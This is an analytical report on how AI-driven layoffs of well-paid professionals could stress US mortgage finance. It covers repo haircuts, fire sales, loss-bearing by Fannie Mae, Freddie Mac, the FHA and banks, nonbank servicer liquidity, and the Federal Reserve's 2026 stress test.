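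Now suppose the asset pays $0.20 only after two pieces of bad news in a row. At the start, lenders need to worry only about the first piece, so the down payment is about 27% and the price is $0.95. If the first piece arrives, lenders must allow for the asset paying only $0.20, and the down payment rises to 71%. The most optimistic investors, who had borrowed to buy, lose all their money. The price falls to $0.69, a drop of about $0.25 before rounding, though no investor's estimate of the average payment has fallen by more than $0.20. The rest of the drop occurs because the most optimistic buyers are gone and the remaining buyers face tighter borrowing terms.

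Bad news does far more damage when it makes investors disagree about how large losses will be. A clear loss of 3% lowers the price by about 3%, but when investors disagree over whether the loss will be 3% or 30%, lenders also demand much larger haircuts. In 2006, people disagreed over whether subprime mortgages would lose 1% or 5%. After the bad news of 2007, they disagreed over whether some of these loans would lose 30% or 80%.

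Down payments on houses followed a similar pattern. Among subprime and "alt-A" borrowers (those between prime and subprime), the half who put the least money down had an average down payment of 13% in early 2000. That fell to 2.7% in the second quarter of 2006, when national house prices peaked. Down payments then rose much faster than prices fell. Easy loans probably pushed prices up, but rising prices also made lenders less careful, and the data don't show how much each effect contributed.

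In slides for the official American inquiry into the financial crisis, Geanakoplos (2010) called the crisis a "double leverage cycle", in which the cycles in housing and securities made each other worse. Trouble in the securities market affects housing by raising the cost of new mortgages. If investors demand a much higher yield to buy bonds backed by jumbo loans, lenders have to charge more for those loans, and buyers can borrow less.

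### Haircuts from 2007 to 2009

Investors often borrow against bonds through a repurchase agreement, or repo. *Securitized banking and the run on repo* (Gorton and Metrick, 2012) gives the example of a bank that sells a $100 bond for $80 and promises to buy it back for $88. In effect, the bank borrows $80 at 10% interest with a haircut of 20%. Repo loans often last one day. If lenders raise the haircut the next morning, the bank loses funding much as it would if depositors withdrew money.

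They collected haircuts on nine classes of collateral, mostly bonds backed by mortgages and other loans, leaving out US Treasury bonds. The average haircut rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50% in late 2008. In their hypothetical repo market of $10 trillion, an average haircut of 20% would leave banks $2 trillion short of funding. They also found that yields on bonds with no link to subprime mortgages moved with fears about the banks, not with the price of subprime debt, as trouble spread to assets whose borrowers were still paying.

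The average weights the nine classes equally, regardless of market size, and counts any class that lenders refused as a 100% haircut. If lenders refused four classes and asked for 10% on the other five, the average would be 50%, even if the four were a small part of the market. ICMA, a trade body whose members include repo dealers, says there are "fundamental flaws" in how Gorton and Metrick calibrated their model.

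*Repo Runs* (Copeland, Martin and Walker, 2014) found that haircuts barely moved during the crisis in the tri-party market, where a clearing bank stands between borrower and lender, though lenders there abruptly stopped funding Lehman Brothers shortly before it failed. *Sizing Up Repo* (Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov, 2014) found that money market funds and similar lenders had financed only a few per cent of privately issued asset-backed bonds through repo, so their withdrawal alone could not have left the banking system trillions short.

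Both sides may be right about different loans. The tri-party studies cover money market funds lending to large dealers, while Gorton and Metrick's haircuts come from loans in which dealers were parties, including loans to hedge funds. Dealers seem to have tightened terms for their clients much more than lenders tightened terms for dealers. So haircuts rose steeply on the riskier mortgage bonds, but the 50% average is a poor guide to the whole market. *The Run on Repo and the Fed's Response* provides some evidence that higher haircuts changed behaviour. It found that when private-market haircuts rose on a given type of collateral, borrowers pledged more of it at the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facilities.

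### Forced selling or worse expected payments

The price of a mortgage pool can fall without anyone being forced to sell. Suppose 10% of the borrowers behind a pool of jumbo mortgages default and each foreclosure loses 30% of the debt. Those losses would lower the pool's value by about 3%. If its value falls by 15%, forced selling could explain the other 12 percentage points, but so could investors fearing that defaults will get worse or wanting more compensation for the risk.

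An index of AAA-rated bonds backed by prime mortgages fell from near 100 in early 2008 to 60 in early 2009. Losses alone would have justified that price only if about 80% of the borrowers had gone into foreclosure and lenders had recovered half of each debt. By mid-2010, losses on these loans were still below 10%. Most of the fall was therefore not justified by the payments investors lost, although nobody could be sure of that in early 2009. But much of the fall was justified for the bonds at the centre of the crisis, such as those built from the riskiest slices of subprime pools, because investors never got that money back.

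In early 2008 Carlyle Capital, a listed investment fund, held $21.7 billion of agency MBS with about $670 million of its own money. At that leverage of 32, a fall of just over 3% in the bonds' value would wipe out the fund's own money. In March its lenders demanded more than $400 million in extra cash within about a week. The fund could not pay, so the lenders seized the bonds and sold them. Investors had some doubts by then about the bonds' guarantors, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but defaults by homeowners played almost no direct part.

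The best evidence on insurers compares similar bonds sold by different owners. In a 2012 study, Merrill, Nadauld and colleagues examined 5,000 repeat trades in privately issued MBS. Insurers that had lost money in their insurance business and also had to report the fall in their bonds' market value accepted much lower prices than other insurers did for comparable bonds. Since the expected payments were about the same, the difference points to pressure on the sellers. The study does not show how far their sales moved the whole market.

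Accounting rules affected which insurers sold downgraded bonds. Ellul, Jotikasthira and colleagues, in *Is Historical Cost Accounting a Panacea?* (2015), found that life insurers, which could mostly keep reporting these bonds at the price they had paid, tended to keep them. Property insurers, which more often had to report market prices, were more likely to sell them. The life insurers instead raised capital by selling other bonds that had gained value, mainly corporate bonds. Rules that prevent a fire sale in one market can therefore move some of the selling to another.

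### Whether displacement could start a spiral

Bond investors would react before displaced professionals used up their savings and defaulted. If a run of large layoffs convinced them that prime borrowers were no longer safe, the prices of privately issued mortgage bonds could fall while delinquency was still low. Lenders would have no past episode from which to estimate the losses, and credit scores and past incomes would no longer show who was likely to keep earning. In both Geanakoplos's theory and Brunnermeier and Pedersen's, this kind of uncertainty raises haircuts.

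Suppose investors disagree over whether the jumbo pool will lose 3% or 15%. A 10% haircut protects a lender against a 3% loss but not a 15% loss, so the lender would probably ask for 20%. An investor with leverage of ten then has to sell more than half of its bonds, even if the loss turns out to be 3%.

Falling bond prices do not set off a spiral of forced sales if the bondholders have borrowed little. An investor who owns the bonds outright can hold them through a 15% fall in price. Long-term loans also protect investors, because the lender cannot change the terms before the loan ends. The danger therefore depends more on who holds the mortgages today and how they fund themselves than on how many mortgages go bad.

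Unaffected buyers can also stop the fall, and mortgage bonds can reach more of them than houses can. A pension fund in Canada can buy a bond backed by San Francisco mortgages much more easily than a family in Ohio can buy a house there. The displaced professionals are also not the natural buyers of these bonds. But a fund that also held loans to software companies could lose money on both at once. If many specialist funds held the same combination, Shleifer and Vishny's problem would return, because the natural buyers would be in financial trouble at the same time as the sellers.

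The Federal Reserve can also be the buyer. In November 2008 it announced that it would buy up to $500 billion of agency MBS, and in March 2009 it raised the total to $1.25 trillion. The law lets it buy agency bonds outright but not bonds backed by jumbo mortgages, although in an emergency it can lend against jumbo bonds with the Treasury's approval. The bonds it can buy therefore carry almost no risk from homeowners' defaults, and they exclude many of the largest loans to highly paid professionals.

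## Who bears losses on US mortgages, and who could run short of cash

When a homeowner stops paying, the servicer, which collects the payments, often has to keep paying investors out of its own money for months. If a foreclosure sale later doesn't cover the debt, whoever bears the credit risk takes the loss, and that may be a different company. A servicer can therefore run out of cash because of loans that will cost it very little in the end.

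### Who carries the risk

| Who bears the credit risk | Home loans, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fannie Mae | About $3.6 trillion |
| Freddie Mac | $3.2 trillion |
| Federal programmes, mainly the FHA and Veterans Affairs | About $2.7 trillion |
| Banks, credit unions, insurers and others that hold loans directly | About $3.4 trillion |
| Investors in private mortgage bonds | About $0.5 trillion |

Freddie Mac's figure is the mid-year balance from its *Form 10-Q* (2026), and the others are approximate. The top three rows make up about 70% of the $13.4 trillion total.

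The Federal Reserve held about $2 trillion of agency mortgage-backed securities (MBS) at the start of 2026, and American banks held more. These investors lose money when interest rates rise, but a homeowner's default hardly affects them, because the guarantor eventually pays them the borrower's full remaining balance.

Some investors would gain from defaults. An MBS of 3% loans might trade at 85 cents on the dollar when new mortgages carry 7% rates. If one of those borrowers defaults, investors get a full dollar back early on debt the market valued at 85 cents. Half of existing mortgages have rates below 4%, so this would apply to a large part of the market.

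### The same foreclosure on four kinds of loan

The couple from the earlier examples stop paying their $480,000 loan. By the time of the foreclosure sale, unpaid interest has raised the debt to about $500,000, and the sale brings in $400,000 after costs. The couple have lost their $120,000 down payment, and $100,000 of the debt remains unpaid.

| Type of loan | Pays first, after the borrower | Pays next | Pays last |
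|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac | Mortgage insurer, if the down payment was under 20% | The guarantor, which passes some losses to other investors | The Treasury, up to a limit, then MBS investors |
| FHA | The FHA's insurance fund, though the servicer bears some costs | The Treasury | The Treasury, without a fixed limit |
| Jumbo loan held by a bank | The bank's reserves and profits | The bank's shareholders | Its creditors and the deposit insurance fund |
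| Loan in a private mortgage bond | Owners of the riskiest class | Owners of the middle classes | Owners of the safest class |

If Freddie Mac guaranteed the couple's loan, it bears the $100,000 loss. It would probably lose less on a neighbour's loan for an identical house bought with 10% down, because it requires insurance on loans above 80% of the home's value. A typical policy on that loan covers 25% of the debt.

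| | 20% down | 10% down |
|---|---|---|
| Debt at foreclosure | $500,000 | $562,000 |
| Recovered from the sale | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Paid by the mortgage insurer | None | $140,000 |
| Left for Freddie Mac | $100,000 | $22,000 |

Freddie Mac would bear the full losses on loans to the careful borrowers in Citrini Research's scenario, who put 20% down. In mid-2026, mortgage insurers covered 22% of Freddie Mac's home loans, with maximum payouts of $182 billion. But those insurers would face claims from across the country at once, and after 2008 several failed or could at first pay only part of what they owed.

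Freddie Mac also pays investors and reinsurers to share losses on large pools of loans, an arrangement called credit risk transfer. It usually keeps the first small slice of a pool's losses, passes on the next slice, and bears anything beyond that. The two main programmes apply to almost $1.7 trillion of loans but would pay out at most $37 billion, so they protect Freddie Mac better in a moderate downturn than in a severe one.

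The FHA pays lenders' claims from a fund built up from borrowers' premiums. If the fund runs short, the Treasury tops it up without a new vote in Congress, as it did with $1.7 billion in 2013. Ginnie Mae, a federal agency, guarantees payment to investors in bonds backed by FHA and veterans' loans.

A bank that keeps a jumbo loan has no guarantor to cover its losses. First Republic, a San Francisco bank that specialised in large mortgages for wealthy customers, failed in 2023. Its borrowers were making their payments, but depositors withdrew their money after rising interest rates cut the value of its low-rate loans. JPMorgan Chase bought about $173 billion of the bank's loans, and the FDIC agreed to bear 80% of credit losses on the home loans for seven years. Until 2030, the FDIC's deposit insurance fund, which other banks pay for, therefore carries much of the risk on loans to some of the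 best-paid borrowers in the scenario's worst-hit city.

The contract for a private mortgage bond sets the order in which classes of investors take losses. A $500 million pool might have a $10 million bottom class, a $20 million middle class and a $470 million top class. Losses of 3%, or $15 million, would wipe out the bottom class and a quarter of the middle one, and the top class would lose nothing. Losses of 15%, or $75 million, would wipe out both lower classes and almost 10% of the top class.

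### Which well-paid borrowers have no guarantee

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could buy loans of up to $832,750 in most counties in 2026, and up to $1,249,125 in the most expensive ones. These limits are high enough to cover the mortgages of many people in the scenario. At a 7% interest rate, an $832,750 loan costs about $5,540 a month, or 37% of a $180,000 salary before tax, so a single earner on that salary could hardly borrow more. Even a buyer putting 20% down on a typical San Francisco home, at $1.48 million, would need a loan of about $1.18 million, which is under the local limit.

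To attract rich customers, banks keep many loans that they could sell to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. These loans have no guarantee, and neither do jumbo loans, which are too large to qualify, or most home equity credit lines. Some self-employed professionals also borrow outside the agencies' rules, and many of their loans back private bonds. Still, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, rather than banks, would probably bear a large part of the losses on displaced professionals' loans.

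Freddie Mac divides its loans by credit score and by current loan-to-value ratio (LTV). Borrowers with scores of 740 or more account for 71% of its home loans, and only 0.04% of those loans were seriously delinquent in June. Because the scores are current, a borrower who misses several payments soon drops out of the 740 group, so the group's delinquency rate will always look low.

The average loan-to-value ratio was 53%. It was 41% on loans made in 2021 or earlier and 74% on loans from 2025. If house prices fell by 15%, the 2025 average would rise to 87%, and a typical borrower from that year could still repay the loan by selling the house. The most exposed prime borrowers are those with credit scores of 740 or more who owe over 80% of their home's value. Their loans make up about 8% of the portfolio, or roughly $250 billion.

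### What Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can absorb

The government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in September 2008, and their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), still runs them in a conservatorship with no end date. They drew about $191 billion from the Treasury after 2008.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have since rebuilt much of their financial strength. Fannie Mae had a net worth of $119.6 billion at the end of September 2026 (Once, 2026, *Fannie Mae posts strongest quarter in a year while setting aside*). Freddie Mac had $77.8 billion in June and earned $3.2 billion in the third quarter, which would bring it to about $81 billion. Their combined net worth of roughly $200 billion equals about 2.6% of everything they guarantee, including loans on apartment buildings.

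Fannie Mae has a $30 billion deficit, though, by its regulator's measure of common equity. The measure leaves out the Treasury's preferred shares, which account for roughly all of Fannie Mae's net worth. Fannie Mae can use that net worth to pay losses now, but to operate independently it would have to settle the Treasury's claim or raise a lot of new capital. Freddie Mac is in a similar position. The Treasury's claim on it was $146.6 billion in June, almost twice its net worth.

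About 15% of the companies' home loans would have to default to use up $200 billion, if each default cost them 20% of the loan after insurance. *Fannie and Freddie* (McBride, 2026) reports that serious delinquency peaked in February 2010, at 5.59% for Fannie Mae and 4.20% for Freddie Mac. Those figures count only the loans in trouble in one month, so more borrowers than that defaulted over the whole crisis. In October 2026 the rates were 0.63% and 0.62%. A 20% loss is also high for a portfolio with an average LTV of 53%, and the companies earn around $30 billion a year that could pay for losses first.

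The Treasury has agreed to provide up to about $254 billion more if Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac run out of net worth. Freddie Mac calls this agreement "critical to keeping us solvent". Unlike Ginnie Mae's guarantees, Fannie's and Freddie's are not legally a debt of the United States, so if the two companies needed more than the Treasury has agreed to provide, MBS investors would depend on Congress.

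The companies' provisions for future losses can mislead anyone looking for early signs of trouble. Freddie Mac added $880 million to its second-quarter profit by releasing reserves, mainly because it had changed how it generates house price scenarios. It then set aside $685 million in the third quarter. Kingsley (2026), in *Freddie Mac grows Q3 revenue despite single-family setbacks*, attributes this to higher projected mortgage rates, which lead borrowers to keep their loans longer and so have more time to default. Serious delinquency barely changed in either quarter. Fannie Mae's finance chief, however, linked its rising delinquencies partly to inflation and high interest rates, especially among lower-income borrowers.

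Several investors and officials have hoped to sell Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac back to private shareholders. In June 2026 analysts expected further delay because the FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, had taken a second job as intelligence chief (Martinez, 2026, *Fannie, Freddie shares dip as Pulte's added role raises questions*). If a sale weakened the Treasury's support, MBS investors would care much more about whether professionals keep their jobs.

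The companies can also buy MBS when other investors are selling, but they have bought less than the $200 billion President Trump implied in a January post. By October their holdings had risen by $57.6 billion, while Freddie Mac's liquidity had fallen by about $40 billion, according to figures from the housing economist Tom Lawler (McBride 2026, *Lawler*).

### Servicers that pay before they get paid

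Nonbank servicers, which take no deposits, owned the servicing rights to 54% of American mortgage balances in 2022, up from 11% in 2008. They handle an even larger share of Ginnie Mae loans. Unlike banks, they cannot borrow from the Federal Reserve in an ordinary emergency.

Consider a servicer with 100,000 loans averaging $300,000. At a fee of 0.25% a year, it earns $75 million. Each borrower owes $2,000 a month in principal and interest and $600 for property tax and insurance. If 5,000 borrowers stop paying for a year, the servicer has to find the money on their behalf:

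| | Loans in Ginnie Mae pools | Fannie Mae loans |
|---|---|---|
| Principal and interest | $120 million (12 months) | $40 million (4 months) |
| Tax and insurance | $36 million | $36 million |
| Total | $156 million | $76 million |

The servicer will recover most of these advances from the borrowers, the guarantor or the foreclosure sale. But in the meantime, missed payments on 5% of its loans have used up cash equal to a year's fees on Fannie Mae loans, or about two years' fees on Ginnie Mae loans. After three missed payments on a Ginnie Mae loan, the servicer can stop advancing by buying the loan out of the pool, but it needs $300,000 to do so.

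Clerical workers are more likely than software engineers to have FHA loans and little saved, so their layoffs may put more strain on nonbank servicers. A laid-off engineer who pays the mortgage from savings for ten months costs the servicer nothing during that time.

Most nonbanks fund themselves with short-term credit lines from banks. They borrow against new mortgages until they sell the loans, and against their servicing rights, whose value comes from future fees. The banks can demand more collateral or refuse to renew the lines. New Century, one of the largest subprime lenders, went bankrupt in April 2007 after its banks cut off its credit. Layoffs could both increase the advances a servicer must make and reduce what it can borrow, because servicing rights lose value when loans default. If interest rates also fell, borrowers would refinance, which ends the fees on their old loans.

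Mortgage servicers and lenders nearly ran short of cash in March 2020. The Mortgage Bankers Association warned that servicers might have to advance $75 billion to $100 billion or more if a quarter of borrowers took forbearance for six months. Lenders were also losing cash on hedges. A lender that promises a borrower a fixed rate normally sells MBS in advance, so that it doesn't lose money if prices fall before the loan closes. When the Federal Reserve began buying MBS on a huge scale to rescue the bond market, prices jumped, and dealers demanded cash at once to cover the lenders' losses on those sales. The lenders would recover most of that cash only when they sold the loans weeks later.

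In April 2020 Ginnie Mae offered to lend servicers money for advances to investors, and the FHFA limited advances of principal and interest on Fannie Mae loans to four months, the limit in the table. The Fed created no lending programme for servicers. Forbearance peaked at about 8% of mortgages, and few servicers used Ginnie Mae's offer. Falling interest rates had set off a refinancing boom that brought servicers record profits. Refinancing also paid off the old loans in full, and servicers could use some of that money for a few weeks before passing it on.

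That source of cash is much weaker in late 2026. Fannie Mae's purchases of refinanced loans fell from $38.4 billion in the second quarter to $18.2 billion in the third, and its economists expect 30-year mortgage rates to average 7.5% throughout 2027. The rating agency Fitch expects no large refinancing wave to help lenders that year (Kingsley, 2026, *Fitch issues stark warning for mortgage servicing recapture in 2027*). Speakers at an October industry summit warned that the lack of refinancing and the pressure of advances were both raising the risk of cash shortages (Kingsley, 2026, *Refinance drought, advance pressures raising liquidity risks for mortgage servicers*).

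A recession would normally lower interest rates and revive refinancing. Sam Valverde, a former acting head of Ginnie Mae, argues in *Housing Downturn Risk Grows for Mortgage Servicers* (2026) that inflation could stop the Fed from cutting them, which would leave servicers short of cash for forbearance and loan modifications. The article is an opinion piece, but the mechanism is plausible.

In 2022 the FHFA and Ginnie Mae announced higher capital and cash requirements for nonbanks, and several states adopted their own. These rules make a servicer more likely to survive a few bad months, but they do little to stop the banks from withdrawing credit. A cash reserve large enough to cover the worst forecasts of 2020 would be very expensive to hold.

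When a servicer fails, borrowers still owe their mortgages, and someone else has to take over the loans. In late 2022 the lender Reverse Mortgage Funding went bankrupt, and Ginnie Mae had to take over its portfolio of more than $20 billion. Texas Capital, one of the company's banks, later sued Ginnie Mae for wiping out its claim on some of the collateral. That experience may make other banks less willing to lend to servicers. In 2024 the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of American regulators, asked Congress to consider an industry-financed fund that would keep failing servicers running until their loans could move to other servicers.

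### Offices and the banks that also hold mortgages

Office loans could hurt some of the same banks at the same time, because companies that replace workers with AI would need less office space. Suppose a building collects $10 million a year in rent and costs $4 million to run. If buyers want a 6% return, the $6 million of net income makes the building worth $100 million. If tenants then rent less space and rent falls by 25%, while running costs stay roughly the same, net income drops to $3.5 million and the value to about $58 million. A $60 million loan at 6% would then exceed the building's value, and the income would not cover the $3.6 million of annual interest.

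Leases often last five or ten years, so this would happen more slowly than a fall in house prices. Office owners were already in trouble because of remote work and higher interest rates. The data firm Trepp put the delinquency rate on office loans in commercial mortgage bonds above 11% in late 2025. In 2023 the economists Jiang, Matvos and colleagues estimated that 44% of office loans were larger than the value of the buildings securing them. Smaller regional banks hold a lot of this debt relative to their capital.

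Office loans are a small market next to home loans, and AI companies have been renting office space in San Francisco. Office loans matter here mainly because a bank that loses money on them has less capital left for jumbo mortgages, even if all its homeowners are paying.

### Private credit and life insurers

In Citrini Research's scenario, the first serious financial losses come in private credit, meaning loans that investment funds make directly to companies. The market exceeds $2.5 trillion by 2026, and the funds have lent heavily to software companies that AI then undercuts. The funds' investors cannot withdraw their money quickly, so the losses should be survivable. But several large fund managers own life insurers and have invested customers' annuity savings in these loans. When the loans default, regulators require insurers to hold more capital against them, so the insurers have to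 raise money or sell assets. Some insurers have also passed risks to related companies in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands, so nobody can quickly tell who has lost what.

Parts of this fit what central banks have found. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) lists private credit among the remaining vulnerabilities, some of which have already made market swings larger. It describes the financing of AI investment as increasingly complex, circular and opaque, and warns that trouble is more likely to spread from one market to another. In 2025, Federal Reserve economists calculated that American life insurers had more exposure to risky corporate debt than they had to subprime mortgage bonds in late 2007.

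There is less evidence for the forced sales. The Bank of England found that "spillovers across markets have been limited", despite higher bond yields and repeated swings in what investors expected AI companies to earn. The Bank focuses mainly on Britain, so this is weaker evidence about American insurers. It is also partly worried that AI will earn too little and lenders to data centres will lose money, whereas in Citrini's scenario software companies default because AI works too well. An insurer could hold both kinds of loan, but they should not all default for the same reason.

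Life insurers may also avoid selling the damaged loans. Ellul and colleagues found that in the last crisis, they tended to keep downgraded mortgage bonds and sell other bonds that had gained value. Annuity holders usually pay a penalty for cashing out early, which slows withdrawals, but a serious scare could lead them to withdraw anyway. Troubled insurers would more likely affect homeowners by buying fewer private mortgage bonds and jumbo loans, which would raise rates on new ones. Buyers with agency loans would be affected much less.

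### How lenders' losses reach the next buyer

A lender's losses can reduce its lending by several times as much. If a bank wants $10 of capital for every $100 of loans and loses $1 billion, it has to raise new capital or hold $10 billion less in loans, the equivalent of 20,000 mortgages of $500,000 each. Agency loans depend less on bank capital because the lender sells them, but guarantors can also tighten their terms. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac added an "adverse market" charge of 0.25% of the loan in March 2008, and raised other fees for riskier borrowers.

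By July 2008, about three quarters of the banks in a Federal Reserve survey said they had tightened standards for prime mortgages in the previous three months. Lending would have fallen anyway, because fewer people wanted to buy homes. To separate the two causes, the economist John Mondragon compared counties by how much they had relied on Wachovia, a large bank ruined by real estate losses. Household borrowing and employment fell further in the counties that had relied on it more. Lenders' losses could therefore put some people out of work and bring more borrowers into trouble. Guren and McQuade's estimate of credit rationing does not include this effect.

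The Urban Institute, a research centre, estimated that lenders would have made about 5.2 million more mortgages between 2009 and 2014 if they had used 2001's lending standards. Most of the missing borrowers had weaker credit scores. The estimate depends on the choice of 2001 as a benchmark, which is reasonable because that year came before the worst of the lending boom.

Jumbo borrowers lost access to loans despite having excellent credit. When investors stopped buying private mortgage bonds in 2007, the extra interest on a jumbo loan rose from about a quarter of a percentage point to more than one point. An extra percentage point of interest reduces what a buyer can borrow for the same monthly payment by about a tenth. New jumbo lending fell by about four fifths between 2006 and 2008.

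The government replaced much of the missing credit for cheaper homes. The FHA's share of loans to home buyers rose from about 4% in 2006 to around 30% in 2009. Congress also raised the agency limit in expensive areas from $417,000 to $729,750 in early 2008, which brought many former jumbo borrowers back under the guarantee. The government could do the same again, but that would move more risk from banks and investors to taxpayers.

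Lenders may tighten credit before they take losses. In April 2020, weeks after the pandemic layoffs began, JPMorgan Chase started requiring a credit score of at least 700 and a 20% down payment for most new home loans. Hardly any of its borrowers had had time to default, but the bank could no longer be sure which applicants would still have a job in a few months.

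## What stress tests cover and what they leave out

Every year the Federal Reserve tests whether the largest American banks could survive a severe recession. In its 2026 test, unemployment rose to 10%, close to the 10.2% in Citrini Research's scenario, and all 32 banks stayed well above their minimum capital requirements. This is good evidence that losses on home loans alone would not cause the big banks to fail. The test is less informative about a lasting loss of professional jobs, because the Fed's hypothetical recession starts with a panic in financial markets and the economy then recovers.

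### From an unemployment rate to a bank's capital

A bank's capital is roughly what its shareholders would have left if it sold everything and repaid its debts. To calculate a bank's capital ratio, regulators divide the strictest measure of capital, common equity tier 1 (CET1), by the bank's risk-weighted assets. Safer assets count for less in that total, with most mortgages counted at half their value and most company loans at full value (Juan Matias De Lucchi, *Smoothing the Stress Test*, Levy Economics Institute, 2026). A bank with $12 billion of CET1 and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 12%.

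The Fed first writes a scenario, with quarterly paths for unemployment, house prices, interest rates and other variables. It then feeds these paths into its models along with data from each bank about its loans. For a single mortgage, the basic calculation is

expected loss = chance of default × share of the debt lost × debt

Suppose house prices fall by 30% and the couple who borrowed $480,000 have a 5% chance of default. Their house is now worth $420,000 and would fetch about $323,000 in a foreclosure, using the 23% discount from Massachusetts. If they defaulted, they would owe about $500,000 with unpaid interest, and the lender would lose $177,000. The expected loss is 5% of that, or about $8,900. If a neighbour with an identical house owed 53% of its original value, which is Freddie Mac's average, the lender would recover nearly all of the debt, and the expected loss would be about $400,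 before legal costs.

The Fed adds up the losses on all of a bank's loans and subtracts them from its projected revenue. If the example bank earned $6 billion before loan losses and lost $8 billion on its loans, its capital would drop to $10 billion and its ratio to 10%, ignoring tax.

The result helps set how much capital the bank must hold. On top of a minimum of 4.5%, each large bank needs a "stress capital buffer" equal to the largest projected fall in its ratio plus four quarters of dividends, or 2.5% if that is higher. For the example bank, a fall of 2 points and dividends worth 0.8 points would mean a buffer of 2.8%. If the Fed leaves a danger out of its scenarios, banks don't have to hold extra capital against it.

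Capital requirements will also adjust slowly to a new danger. The Fed has frozen the buffers until 2027. According to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026), the Fed's board voted 6–1 in September 2026 to average each bank's results over two years and to invite public comment on the scenarios every year. If the Fed included mass job losses from AI in the 2028 scenario, when averaging begins, the buffers would at first reflect only half of the effect.

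### The Federal Reserve's 2026 test

The table compares the severe scenario in the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) with Citrini's.

| | Federal Reserve | Citrini Research |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 10% in the third quarter of 2027 | 10.2% in June 2028 |
| Share prices | Down 58% | Down 38% |
| House prices | Down 30% nationally in two years | Down 8% to 11% in three cities in one year |
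| Commercial property prices | Down 39% | No figure |

The similar unemployment rates are a coincidence, since the Fed's rules call for a peak of at least 10%. The Fed's scenario has much larger falls in house and share prices than Citrini's.

The 32 banks would lose nearly $708 billion over nine quarters, the Federal Reserve (2026) reports. Loans account for $625 billion of this, and the rest comes from trading, securities and other items. The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) breaks down the loan losses:

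| Type of loan | Projected losses | Share of balances lost |
|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | $22.5 billion | 1.5% |
| Second mortgages and HELOCs | $5.5 billion | 3.2% |
| Commercial property | $76.5 billion | 8.8% |
| Business loans | $158.2 billion | 9.0% |
| Credit cards | $203.0 billion | 17.1% |

First mortgages account for less than 4% of the loan losses, although these figures imply that the banks hold more first-mortgage debt (about $1.5 trillion) than card debt (about $1.2 trillion). Card debt has no collateral, whereas most mortgage borrowers have enough equity to protect the lender even when home prices fall by 30%. The loss rate on commercial property is almost six times that on first mortgages, which supports the concern that office loans could weaken banks before home loans do.

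Over the nine quarters, the banks' revenue would cover their losses almost exactly, leaving a combined pre-tax profit of $1.2 billion. Their average capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2% after a year, then recover to 12.7%. It falls first because banks must set money aside for bad loans early in a recession, while revenue arrives steadily. The lowest ratio at any bank would be 6.7%, at First Citizens, which bought much of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 and so lends to many technology companies.

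If losses on first mortgages were ten times as large as the Fed projects, the banks would lose about another $200 billion, or 1.6% of their risk-weighted assets. Their average capital ratio would then fall to a low of about 9.6%, still more than twice the minimum. A few banks with many home loans would do worse than average, but losses on first mortgages alone seem unlikely to bring down the group.

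### What a lasting loss of jobs would change

The recession in the Fed's stress test begins when investors suddenly refuse to take risks. Share prices collapse, households spend less, and companies then cut jobs and investment. In an AI displacement scenario, the layoffs would come first, possibly while companies were still profitable and share prices were high. House prices would probably fall less at first than the 30% in the Fed's test.

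Real disposable income, meaning household income after tax and inflation, falls by only about 1% in the Fed's scenario. It reaches its low point at the end of 2026 and starts to recover while unemployment is still rising. The Fed's model calculates income largely from total output. If the people losing work were unusually well paid and their employers kept producing as much without them, household income could fall further than the model would project from output, and it might not recover on the same schedule.

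The results also cover only nine quarters, ending in March 2028, and unemployment doesn't peak until the seventh. A household with ten months of savings that lost its income at the start of July 2027 would miss its first mortgage payment in May 2028, after the test had ended. The test partly allows for late defaults, because the Fed makes banks hold reserves for losses expected soon after the nine quarters and the scenario itself runs to March 2029. But it has no version in which borrowers spend several years unable to find work at close to their old pay.

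The scenario describes the American economy with sixteen variables, including a single national unemployment rate, but none gives job losses by occupation, income or city. This may be good enough for a typical recession, because the models are based on past recessions, in which less-educated workers usually lost the most jobs. If AI put many professionals out of work, the models could project losses that are too low on large loans to them. The projected losses on credit cards and loans to poorer borrowers could also be too high, if those borrowers kept their jobs.

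Falling interest rates help the banks in the Fed's scenario. The yield on 10-year Treasury bonds, which mortgage rates tend to follow, drops from 4.1% to 2.3% by the end of 2026. Mortgage rates fall by less, to about 5.7%, because investors demand a larger premium for mortgage risk. Actual mortgage rates were above 7% in October 2026. Lower yields raise the value of bonds that banks already own, and the Fed projects a gain to capital of about $43 billion, mainly for this reason.

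De Lucchi objects that the Fed has ruled out a recession in which interest rates stay high. In the Fed's model, rising unemployment lowers inflation and lets the central bank cut rates to almost zero. If higher costs were driving inflation, the Fed might keep rates high while people lost their jobs. De Lucchi also argues that the test counts the interest banks earn when rates are high but misses much of the value their bonds and fixed-rate loans lose. The largest projected fall in the banks' average capital ratio shrank from 2.8 percentage points in the 2024 test to 1.6 in 2026, which De Lucchi attributes to higher projected revenue, not to lower losses.

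The Federal Reserve agrees that higher interest rates raised projected revenue in 2026. It is less clear whether this weakness matters for AI displacement. Companies that replaced staff with cheaper software would have lower costs, which should eventually reduce inflation and allow rate cuts. But with consumer prices rising 3.7% a year in late 2026, the layoffs could easily come before the rate cuts.

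The Bank of England's 2025 bank capital stress test covered the harder combination, in which unemployment rose to 8.5% and house prices fell by 28% while the Bank's own interest rate rose to 8%. All seven lenders tested stayed above their minimum capital requirements. Because most British borrowers must refix their mortgage rate every few years, the scenario also put more direct pressure on households than the American one did.

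### Feedback from banks to house prices

The Fed decides how far house prices fall in its stress test before it calculates any bank's losses, and it doesn't change the price path however much the banks lose. Its rules set the size of the fall mainly by comparing house prices with incomes, which is why prices fall 30% in the 2026 test and fell 33% in the 2025 test. The Fed also assumes that each bank's assets stay about the same size throughout, so no bank in the test cuts its lending.

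This leaves out the step in which lenders' losses reduce the number of buyers and lower prices again. A 30% fall may be large enough to include a lot of this feedback already, as the price falls after 2007 did. If so, the stress test is a fair measure of whether banks would survive the end of a cascade. It doesn't test whether a first fall of 10% would grow into one of 30%.

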